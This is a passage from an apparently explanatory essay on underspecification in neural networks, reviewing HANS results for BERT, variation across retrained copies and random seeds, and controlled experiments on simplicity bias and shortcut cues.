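For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. Templates let them control for other explanations of failure. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together plausibly in any combination, so a network could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd, such as one in which a book reads a student. Some pairs depend on knowing what can follow a verb, such as that "believed" can introduce a clause. For those pairs, they used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in each relevant pattern in the MNLI training set.

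Four networks were trained on MNLI. DA matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence. SPINN combines them according to a grammatical tree from a separate parser. BERT was one of the strongest language models at the time. It first learned from a huge amount of ordinary text (pretraining), then from MNLI (fine-tuning). The other three learned from MNLI alone.

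When the hypothesis followed from the premise, all four networks were right at least 93 per cent of the time. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the MNLI test set and on the HANS pairs where each heuristic fails.

| | MNLI | Lexical overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
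| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the misleading pairs. Scores so far below chance are more informative than scores near it, because difficulty with the sentences alone would not explain such consistent errors. People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but they made different mistakes. Crowd workers were right on 75 per cent of the pairs where the hypothesis followed and 77 per cent of those where it didn't, and three linguists were right on 97 per cent overall.

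BERT did not apply the heuristics uniformly. It always wrongly judged that "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor". But when the premise was that someone saw the doctor and the lawyer, it correctly rejected "The doctor saw the lawyer" 39 per cent of the time. Given a conditional sentence, it correctly judged about half the time that the "if" clause did not follow, but it never did so for the main clause. The three heuristics describe most of BERT's errors but do not fully identify the rule it had learned.

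### Adding the missing counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the networks would learn a better rule from different data. They generated 30,000 new pairs from the same templates, added them to the 392,702 MNLI training examples, and retrained the networks. BERT and ESIM then scored 99 or 100 per cent on every part of HANS, and their MNLI scores rose very slightly. SPINN scored at least 90 per cent on every part of HANS, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 67.0 to 63.9 per cent.

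DA still scored only 26 per cent on examples where lexical overlap is misleading. It ignores word order, so no amount of data could have taught it to distinguish "The doctors visited the lawyer" from "The lawyer visited the doctors". DA's original failure was therefore partly due to its architecture, and provides little evidence about whether MNLI determines the intended rule. ESIM's failure is better evidence, because ESIM could represent a rule that succeeds on HANS but learned a different rule when trained on MNLI.

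A network might score well on these templates by memorizing them. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues withheld six of the 30 types of pair from training and tested on those six. They did this five times, with a different six each time. BERT's results are most revealing when two similar types have opposite answers. The table gives its accuracy after training on MNLI alone and after training on MNLI plus the other HANS types.

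| Premise begins or contains | Hypothesis does not follow | Hypothesis follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably" / "Certainly" | 8, then 84 | 100, then 96 |
| "said that" / "remembered that" | 22, then 98 | 99, then 43 |
| "Unless" / "Because" | 50, then 100 | 100, then 3 |
| Passive verb | 0, then 0 | 100, then 0 |

The retrained BERT learned to treat "probably" and "certainly" differently although the added pairs included neither type, which looks like real transfer. Its perfect score on "unless" is less impressive, since it also answered "non-entailment" to nearly all the "because" pairs. It had switched from usually accepting such clauses to nearly always rejecting them, without learning to distinguish the two words.

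The two results for passive sentences come from separate runs. When the added pairs included only passives whose hypothesis followed, BERT also accepted all the passives whose hypothesis did not follow. When they included only passives whose hypothesis did not follow, it rejected all the passives whose hypothesis did. The new examples removed one ambiguity from the training data but introduced another. In each run, the added passives fitted both the correct rule and a simpler one about passive verbs in general, and BERT learned the simpler one.

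Some of the improvement from the extra training carried over to a separate dataset of quite different sentences, which compare animals and the like. The sentences in each pair share all their words but reverse who is compared with whom. BERT's accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

### Weak evidence or a biased learner

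HANS seems to show that training data underdetermine a capability, but the MNLI training set contains counterexamples to all three heuristics. A learner that accounted for those counterexamples would have rejected the heuristics. The data might therefore have determined the right answer, and the networks might have failed because of their bias towards simple rules.

McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise and the answer is entailment, as the lexical-overlap heuristic predicts, and 261 in which the words overlap in the same way but the answer is something else. The corresponding counts are 1,274 and 72 for the subsequence heuristic, and 1,004 and 58 for the constituent heuristic. In 133 of the 261 cases, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when "I don't care" precedes "I care". A network could learn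 a separate rule about negation for those 133 and still use the heuristic for everything else.

A rule that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words, and otherwise answers as a careful person would, would differ from that person on 261 of the 392,702 examples in the MNLI training set, or 0.07 per cent. Adding an exception for negation lowers this to 0.03 per cent. Crowd workers match the MNLI labels only about 92 per cent of the time, so an ordinary test score could not reveal such a small difference. On HANS, however, the rule without that exception differs from the careful person on half the pairs. In the earlier notation, almost any tolerance $r$ loose enough to admit the rule that people use also admits this one, so $U(r,Q)$ is at least one half when $Q$ is HANS.

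The objection is still correct that the data do not support the rules equally. McCoy and colleagues infer this from SPINN, which did better than DA and ESIM on some misleading pairs after training on the same examples. This is weak evidence, since SPINN's best score was 11 per cent and it relied on a parser. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa on MNLI for 20 passes through the data, although three or four are usually enough. A BERT without pretraining scored 49.9 per cent on HANS as a whole, where a network that always follows the heuristics scores 50. The pretrained BERT scored 62.5 per cent, and the largest RoBERTa scored 77.1.

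Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailment examples from MNLI, starting with those that had the most word overlap between premise and hypothesis. With 6.4 per cent removed, most of the pretrained networks fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random made no difference. The pretrained networks had evidently been learning from the counterexamples, which also took them longer to fit. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would have ended up with a worse rule. Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailment examples in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. That is well above the earlier count of 261 but still less than 0.2 per cent of the training set.

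Changing how a network learns from the same examples also helps. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on MNLI but gave less weight to examples a network could answer from surface patterns alone. BERT's HANS score rose from 52.4 to 65.0 per cent, while its MNLI accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. Individual HANS scores are unreliable, however. They varied by several points between runs, and *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) found large differences on HANS among 100 copies of BERT with similar MNLI scores.

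Ravuru and Srivastava also tested which surface patterns the networks used. They had a language model rewrite examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer, then measured how much a network's confidence in the associated answer dropped. Of ten patterns that predicted an answer in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on one of the most predictive, which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. A pattern can therefore strongly predict an answer in the data without the network using it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes earlier work that predicts a feature's influence from how easily the network can extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning examples provide.

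A model can rely on a shortcut even when it has the ability to do better. Earlier tests had shown that the same version of BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which at a minimum requires telling subjects from objects. But it scored 0 per cent on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that the comparatively brief training on MNLI erased BERT's knowledge of the distinction. They think BERT could identify subjects and objects, but that training on MNLI did little to make it use that information when judging whether one sentence follows from another. This resembles the image networks that encoded shape but classified by texture.

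The most reasonable reading is that MNLI contained a little evidence against the heuristics, and the learner's bias determined how much effect it had. This weakens any claim that the data left the choice entirely open, but it does not show that data constrain capabilities more than goals. If a bias towards simple rules can outweigh a few hundred counterexamples to a wrong skill, it could also outweigh as many counterexamples to a wrong goal.

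### Language models since BERT

The heuristics persist in much larger networks fine-tuned on the task. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a small part of MNLI. Both scored at least 92 per cent on MNLI and at least 99 per cent on HANS pairs where the heuristics give the right answer. Where the heuristics mislead, Llama scored 39.2 per cent and Qwen 45.1 per cent, far better than the original BERT but still below chance. The test is severe because a small part of MNLI probably contains only a handful of counterexamples. Both models also date from 2024 and were small even then, so their scores are a poor guide to how the largest current systems would do.

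Gao and colleagues also tried stating the intended rule explicitly, which the training examples had not done, but this only partly offset the bias. Adding a correct principle to each training example raised Llama's score on the misleading pairs to 42.3 per cent but lowered Qwen's to 43.4. A second method rewarded the right answer after a correct principle and penalized the same answer after a misleading principle. In tests where the models saw no principle, this method raised Llama's score to 47.5 per cent and Qwen's to 50.3.

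The same heuristics still help on newer datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set of inference problems about Southeast Asian cultures, tested a rule based only on how many words the two sentences share. The rule scored 57 per cent on a combined measure of precision and recall on the unfiltered examples, and 40 per cent on a filtered, harder set. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do better on inferences about metaphors when the sentences shared more words. This is only a correlation, and pairs with less overlap may simply be harder.

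Language models can also attempt NLI without fine-tuning, from a prompt that may include a few solved examples. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families this way, on HANS and four other datasets. The models did poorly on HANS with no solved examples. Their accuracy rose considerably with one example and levelled off at around ten. Two of the Llama models were much larger than the one in the fine-tuning experiment, and the larger models generally did better. Memorization is unlikely to explain these results, because a search of the training text used for two similar models found almost no overlap with HANS.

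A model can score near chance overall because it follows the heuristics on every pair, or because it hasn't understood what kind of answer the prompt calls for. The rapid improvement suggests that the second problem caused much of the initial failure. One solved example is far too little to teach a model the difference between a subject and an object, so the model must already have had most of the grammar it needed, and the example helped it apply that grammar to the task.

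## Retraining the same network with different random seeds

A network may learn the wrong rule because the data or the architecture favoured it, or because several rules fitted the data equally well and chance determined which one it learned. A single trained network isn't enough to distinguish these causes. Training the same network many times, changing only the random seed, tests for the role of chance, because any difference between the learned rules must come from chance. A defect that the data favour, such as the reliance on surgical ink, should appear in every copy, as D'Amour and colleagues point out.

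### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples varied. On held-out MNLI examples, the copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

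The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, the set of template sentences on which simple heuristics often mislead. The table shows the copies' lowest, average and highest accuracy, in per cent, on six kinds of wrong inference. A copy is right if it rejects the inference, and random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Wrong inference | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
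| "The senators mentioned the artist", so "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so "The doctors saw the manager" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", so "The senators ran" | 14 | 41 | 70 |
| "The managers near the scientist shouted", so "The scientist shouted" | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| "The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers" | 0 | 1 | 4 |
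| "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author", so "The athletes saw the author" | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the original HANS experiment, BERT scored 0 per cent on sentences that swap subject and object. The results from the 100 copies suggest that this score was, by chance, at the low end of a wide range, and that BERT sometimes learns from MNLI to use the distinction between subject and object.

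A copy that scores 0 per cent on the swaps accepts all of them, while the best copy rejects 66.2 per cent, so the two disagree on about two-thirds of the swaps. Their MNLI scores differ by at most 1.2 percentage points. Ordinary training can therefore produce either rule, which a large value of $U(r,Q)$ alone would not show.

A general bias against answering "entailment" is unlikely to explain most of the range in the copies' scores on wrong inferences. Such a bias would raise a copy's score on these inferences without any improvement in how it handles grammar, but it should also make the copy reject more correct inferences. Although there was some trade-off of this kind, every copy accepted at least 93 per cent of the correct inferences in the lexical-overlap part of HANS, which includes the swaps.

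### How much of the spread is noise

Differences in accuracy between training runs can also be due to chance when the test set is small. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage was almost entirely luck.

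A simple model accounts for this. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs gets test example $i$ wrong, and that a run's error on one example does not make an error on another any more or less likely. With $n$ examples, the standard deviation of the accuracy across runs is then

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

For the fully trained networks, this formula predicts 0.145 points, and the observed figure was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

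The networks had nearly equal accuracy but gave different answers. After somewhat longer training, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 5.19 per cent of the test images, almost as many as a typical network got wrong. When Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed but multiplied one starting weight in one of them by 1.001, they disagreed on 5.14 per cent. The seed therefore has no special importance, because training amplifies almost any small difference.

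Noise of this kind cannot explain the HANS results. Each type of inference has 1,000 sentence pairs, so independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points, but the standard deviation for the swaps was 17 points. However, the pairs from one template are almost the same question, so a small change in a network could reverse hundreds of answers at once. The wide range shows that the copies handle this construction differently, but they could still be similar in most other respects.

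Jordan also found larger genuine differences when the test images came from a new source. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points for ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points for sketches. Fifty runs would typically include two that differ by more than a point on sketches. The spread on HANS is far larger, so the effect of chance depends heavily on the task and the test.

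A run's accuracy on sketches predicted almost nothing about its accuracy on ObjectNet, another test set that differs systematically from ImageNet. It predicted only about 14 per cent of the variation in accuracy on a set that itself contains many sketch-like pictures. A developer who kept the best run on one shifted test would therefore have little reason to expect it to beat the other runs on other shifted tests.

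### Two regions of the loss surface

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether the 100 BERT copies had ended up in different places or were scattered around the same one. Every setting of a network's weights can be pictured as a point on a landscape whose height is the loss. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two copies, the points on the straight line between them are

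$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on MNLI at points along such lines. The loss stayed low between two of the copies that did best on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, and also between two of the copies that did worst. It rose and then fell again between one of the best and one of the worst.

They then grouped all the copies by the height of the ridges between them, using only MNLI examples, which produced one group of 88 and another of 12. On the misleading lexical-overlap pairs, the larger group averaged 30.1 per cent and the smaller one 9.6 per cent, and no copy in the smaller group scored above about 16 per cent. On MNLI, the averages were 84.4 and 83.9 per cent.

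The smaller group seems to have learned to compare the words in the two sentences while mostly ignoring grammar. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar, which made it better on swaps but more prone to the constituent heuristic of assuming that the premise entails any complete clause in it. A high score on part of HANS can therefore reflect a missing skill. Copies that did well on the misleading constituent pairs tended to belong to the smaller group, probably because they were worse at recognizing clauses.

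Juneja and colleagues tested whether more training would move the weaker copies to the better region, using 100 copies of BERT trained to recognize whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Copies near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger group as training continued, but those well inside either group moved further in.

The pull towards the larger group is a small-scale version of the "attractor well" that Soares describes, in which many kinds of training lead to the same competence. It is a weak version because the larger group still scored well below chance on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs, and its members' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 11 points.

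The two regions are also less separate than they appear along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths between them along which the MNLI loss hardly changed. Networks along these paths did poorly on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs, so there are many low-loss settings that follow bad rules and that ordinary training seldom reaches. The groups also depend on details of training. They largely disappeared when the researchers trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network, and they were not apparent in RoBERTa, which was pretrained for much longer and did better on HANS.

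Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, joined the lower layers of one copy to the upper layers of another to find where in the network good and bad copies differ. They used the ten copies that scored best on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs and the ten that scored worst. Joins in the first three-quarters of the network had almost no effect on MNLI accuracy. Joins nearer the top lowered it noticeably when they combined a good copy with a bad one, but hardly at all when both copies were good or both were bad. The important differences are therefore in the last few layers. This is partly to be expected, because all the copies started with identical lower layers and fine-tuning may have changed them only slightly.

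### Stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues evaluate their retrained networks on "stress tests". Some compare accuracy across subgroups, such as people with different skin types. Others measure accuracy on data from a changed source, such as images with added noise. Contrastive tests alter individual inputs and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

They also say that, to count as evidence, the variation should be large, should not be predictable from in-distribution scores, and should reflect systematic differences between the networks. They report evidence of underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language and prediction from health records, although they call some of it subtle.

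The source of the ambiguity is easy to see in polygenic risk scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Many variants nearly always occur together, so researchers sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, to build 1,000 scores for predicting the pressure inside the eye, which differed in the variants they kept.

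All 1,000 predicted eye pressure about equally well for British participants. Their accuracy varied much more for participants whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking in both. The standard method of choosing variants did slightly better than random choice for the British participants and no better for the others. A variant that affects eye pressure and one that merely occurs alongside it are interchangeable as predictors only in populations where the two occur together.

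The variation here came from the choice of genetic variants instead of a random seed. Researchers had treated that choice as unimportant because it barely affected in-distribution accuracy, so it raises the same problem as a random seed does. But domain knowledge could reduce the ambiguity here, for example by identifying which variants affect the trait.

A theoretical example from D'Amour and colleagues shows that keeping a better run may not solve the problem. They analysed a network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second. When such networks are very large, two with different random weights have the same in-distribution error but compute very different functions. For either network, there is a small shift that, when added to every input, triples its error but hardly affects the other's. Switching to the other network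 avoids this weakness, but that network is similarly vulnerable to a different shift. This is a worst case, since choosing the harmful shift requires knowing the network's weights.

### Language models trained from scratch

All the BERT copies shared their pretraining, so the experiment varied only a small part of training. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that repeating the pretraining would have produced even more variety. Pretraining is expensive, and researchers have mostly repeated it with small models.

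*PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, a family of language models built for research, with nine seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed determined both the starting weights and the order of the text. Training was generally very consistent, with a few outliers. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that two of the nine new runs at the largest size differed from the other seven much more than those seven differed from each other. Both had sudden rises in loss during training and unusual performance, so they are better evidence of unstable training than of several rules fitting the data equally well.

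Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed five seeds at each size throughout training. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. If $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that two models give to token $s$, their Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

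It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

The models became more alike while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, even though all were getting better at prediction. In the last and longest phase, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The models converged most on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they were further apart at the end of training than before it began.

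These results are the best support here for the view that models become more alike as they become more competent. The trend may be stronger than it looks, because the five seeds include one of the two unusual runs at the largest size. The results on rare words also fit this view, since training provides the least evidence about them. But 410 million weights is very small by current standards, and most of the measurements used text from the same source as the training text, the kind of data on which the BERT copies also agreed closely.

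Larger models can be less consistent than smaller ones. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing, using 3,668 sentence pairs. The estimated standard deviation of genuine accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Other researchers have traced such differences to unstable fine-tuning and suggest that smaller, more gradual weight adjustments can reduce them. The result may therefore have little to do with how much larger models learn in pretraining.

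### Shortcuts that every run takes

Comparing retrained copies of a network cannot reveal a shortcut that every copy takes. In the last two rows of the HANS table, all 100 copies of BERT accepted nearly every false inference from a passive sentence and nearly every inference that treated one half of an "or" sentence as true. On at least five of the 15 kinds of misleading pair, no copy scored above 5 per cent. A developer who kept the best of the 100 copies would have got 66 per cent on the swaps but only 4 per cent on the passives.

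BERT can learn a different rule about passives, as it did in the original HANS experiment after training on added examples. Something in MNLI, the pretrained weights or the training procedure must therefore have led all 100 copies to the same mistake. Changing the seed cannot show which, because the copies shared all three. To find out, researchers have to change one of the three, preferably using training data for which they already know which rules fit.

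## Controlled experiments in which several rules fit the training data

To find out why a network learns one rule instead of another, researchers train it on examples that each contain two known cues, either of which predicts the label. They then scramble one cue at a time in the test examples. If accuracy falls to the level of guessing, the network relied on the scrambled cue, and if accuracy doesn't change, it ignored that cue. Researchers may also train the same kind of network on the neglected cue alone, to check that the network could have learned that cue. The stars and moons task had the same basic design. Later experiments also vary the cues themselves to learn what determines which one a network uses.

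### Digits stacked on photographs

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images by stacking handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four convolutional networks of different designs learned to classify these images perfectly, but all four used only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their outputs. Yet one of the designs, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had to learn from the photographs alone.

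That figure also shows a small flaw in the design. A GoogLeNet that used only the photographs would have made nearly 5 per cent more errors, so for this learner the digits were slightly better evidence as well as simpler. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by making each example a list of numbers, every one of which predicted the label perfectly. The first number was high for one label and low for the other, so a single threshold separated the labels. Each of the others fell into five bands that alternated between the labels, so a rule based on it needed four thresholds. The researchers defined simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces needed to form the boundary between the labels.

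Networks of several types relied entirely on the simple number, in one case when the input also contained 249 banded numbers. This tendency to learn the simplest adequate rule is called simplicity bias. When the researchers removed the simple number, the networks learned the banded ones from the same amount of data and again scored 100 per cent.

The bias persisted even when the simple rule was less accurate. In another version, the simple number was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so no rule based on it alone could exceed 95 per cent accuracy on new examples. The other numbers, now with seven bands each, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks scored 94 to 95 per cent on new examples, and scrambling the simple number reduced them to guessing. They scored at least 98 per cent on the training examples, presumably because they memorized many of the uninformative ones. Searching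 over four training settings did not help. The training data favoured the banded numbers in this version, but the networks still learned the simple rule.

Combining several separately trained networks did not help either, because each relied on the simple number. The 100 copies of BERT had the same problem with passive sentences.

### How easily a network can extract a cue

Simplicity is hard to define for ordinary pictures, but Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a way to measure it without a definition. They generated pictures of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, passed them through untrained networks, and trained a linear classifier to predict each property from the upper layers' activations. Colour was easiest to predict, followed by shape and then texture.

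The order was the same after training. When colour and shape both identified the label perfectly, colour became much easier to read from the trained network than shape. When shape and texture both did, shape was easier to read than texture. In some layers, the property that was harder to read had also become harder to read than it was before training. For both architectures tested, a measurement on an untrained network therefore predicted which of two equally predictive cues would be easier to read from its layers after training. Hermann and Lampinen did not test which cue determined the network's answers in this experiment.

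The order is also the reverse of the texture bias in networks trained on ImageNet. The textures and shapes in the images can evidently change which cue is easier, so nobody can infer a network's preferences from its architecture alone.

In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested the network's answers. Each input had an easy cue, which a single linear layer could extract, and a hard cue, which required combining several values. When the hard cue matched the label 90 per cent of the time and the easy cue only 80 per cent, the network still relied more on the easy cue.

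Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave the two influences names. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it. To vary them independently, they built each input $x$ from a shortcut cue $z_s$ and a core cue $z_c$:

$$x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and $a_s$ and $a_c$ set how strongly each cue appears in the input. The best possible classifier would use both cues, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. When the shortcut was right 85 per cent of the time and the core cue 90 per cent, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and deeper networks did so to a greater degree. Networks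 without nonlinear units showed little of this bias.

They also derived an approximate rule for very wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. Let $\mu$ be the distance of a cue's average value from zero, which increases with the cue's predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's strength. Predictivities of 85 and 90 per cent correspond to $\mu$ of about 1.04 and 1.28, so the network should favour the less reliable cue once it is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The rule predicts only the direction of the bias, and it rests on several simplifying assumptions.

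Availability matters in photographs too. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained networks to distinguish water birds from land birds, using images in which the bird indicated the label 99 per cent of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Accuracy on these images rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or removed the background's colour.

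### When more data changes the rule

Simplicity bias might seem to imply that a network will always stick with the easy cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the choice depends on how much data there is. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A learner pays $L(p)$ bits to describe a rule $p$, and then an average of $D(p)$ extra bits per example because the rule predicts imperfectly. With $N$ examples, the part of the total that depends on the rule is

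$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

A complex rule $c$ costs more to describe than a simple rule $s$, but it may save bits on every example. The learner should therefore switch from $s$ to $c$ at

$$N^* = \frac{L(c)-L(s)}{D(s)-D(c)}$$

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with the digits' colour as an easier but usually less reliable clue. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another version, the pictures also carried watermarks, which were highly predictive for a network that memorized many arbitrary patterns. Reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate amount of data, after which the networks switched to the watermarks. Across all the variants, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

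Hermann and Lampinen's 2020 experiment with easy and hard cues used only 256 training examples, so the network might not have relied on the less reliable cue if it had been trained on more data. But if two cues predict the label equally well, the denominator of $N^*$ is zero and no amount of data causes a switch. The theory also takes inductive bias as an input. To estimate $L$, Marty and colleagues trained networks on one cue at a time and measured how quickly the networks learned it.

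Timing matters as well as quantity. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that networks relied less on texture when texture was a poor predictor early in training, but later fine-tuning on data full of shortcuts could quickly undo the benefit.

### Word order and sentence structure

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) applied the same design to grammar, a more demanding skill than extracting a colour. They trained networks to turn English statements into questions, using only examples that fitted both of two rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the second rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules differ on a sentence such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", where the correct question begins with "Do" but the second rule produces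 "Don't".

A second task was to put past-tense sentences into the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should agree with "zebra", but a rule based on word order would make it agree with "yaks", the nearest noun. Again, the training examples fitted both rules.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which networks followed the rule based on sentence structure when the two rules disagreed. Each figure is the median of 100 training runs. LSTMs and GRUs are standard network designs that process a sentence word by word. Attention lets a network use the whole input while producing its output.

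| Network | Questions | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2 | 4 |
| GRU | 1 | 4 |
| GRU with attention based on location | 78 | 0 |
| GRU built around correct grammatical trees | 99 | 94 |
| GRU built around incorrect trees | 5 | 7 |

Only the network built around correct trees favoured the rule based on sentence structure on both tasks. Its architecture supplied this preference, but suitable data could override it. When McCoy, Frank and Linzen added examples that fit only one rule, the tree network and the ordinary GRU could each learn whichever rule the examples supported.

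Some of the influences had no obvious connection to grammar. Limiting the size of the values inside an LSTM with location-based attention raised its score on questions from 5 to 43 per cent. Scores for one of the simplest recurrent designs also ranged from 17 to 90 per cent, depending on the random seed.

The experiment also tested whether training on one task can determine which rule a network learns for another. The argument about capabilities assumes that it can, because many tasks are supposed to teach the same general lessons. McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained an ordinary GRU on both tasks at once, with unambiguous examples for only one of them. Unambiguous examples of verb agreement hardly helped with questions, raising the score from 1 per cent after training on questions alone to 9 per cent at best. Unambiguous questions raised the score on verb agreement to 99 per cent, but only after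 the researchers had made the sentences in the two tasks more alike. They suspect that the question data then contained nearly the same agreement patterns that the other task lacked, in which case the network had not learned a general lesson about grammar.

These networks were small and had no pretraining. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) cites work reporting that pretraining gives similar networks a bias towards rules based on sentence structure. Earlier data can therefore create the bias that determines which rule a network learns from later data.

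### Forcing networks to learn different rules

Ordinary retraining may never produce some of the rules that fit the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately looked for such rules. Each of their pictures had four tiles: an MNIST digit, a digit from the SVHN dataset, a pullover or coat, and a car or truck. During training, all four tiles indicated the label. A network trained in the usual way was right 99.8 per cent of the time when only the MNIST tile indicated the label, and about half the time when only one of the other tiles did.

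They then trained eight networks together with an extra penalty. A network's input gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, records how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel. For each pair of networks, the penalty was

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla f_1(x), \nabla f_2(x)\big)$$

The first penalty is zero when the two gradients are at right angles, so it pushes the networks to depend on different aspects of the picture. On its own, it mostly produced networks that relied on a few isolated pixels, so a second penalty discouraged sensitivity to changes that do not occur in natural pictures. After some further training, the best network for each tile scored 99.7 per cent on MNIST, 90.9 on SVHN, 81.4 on clothes and 67.4 on vehicles. Networks trained on data in which only the relevant tile was informative scored 99.9, 92.4, 80.8 and 68.6.

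The last figure shows that the four tiles were not equally useful to these networks, although an ideal observer could have used any of them. A network that relied only on vehicles would have misclassified nearly a third of the in-distribution examples, so a developer who chose networks by validation score, the accuracy on an in-distribution test, would have rejected it.

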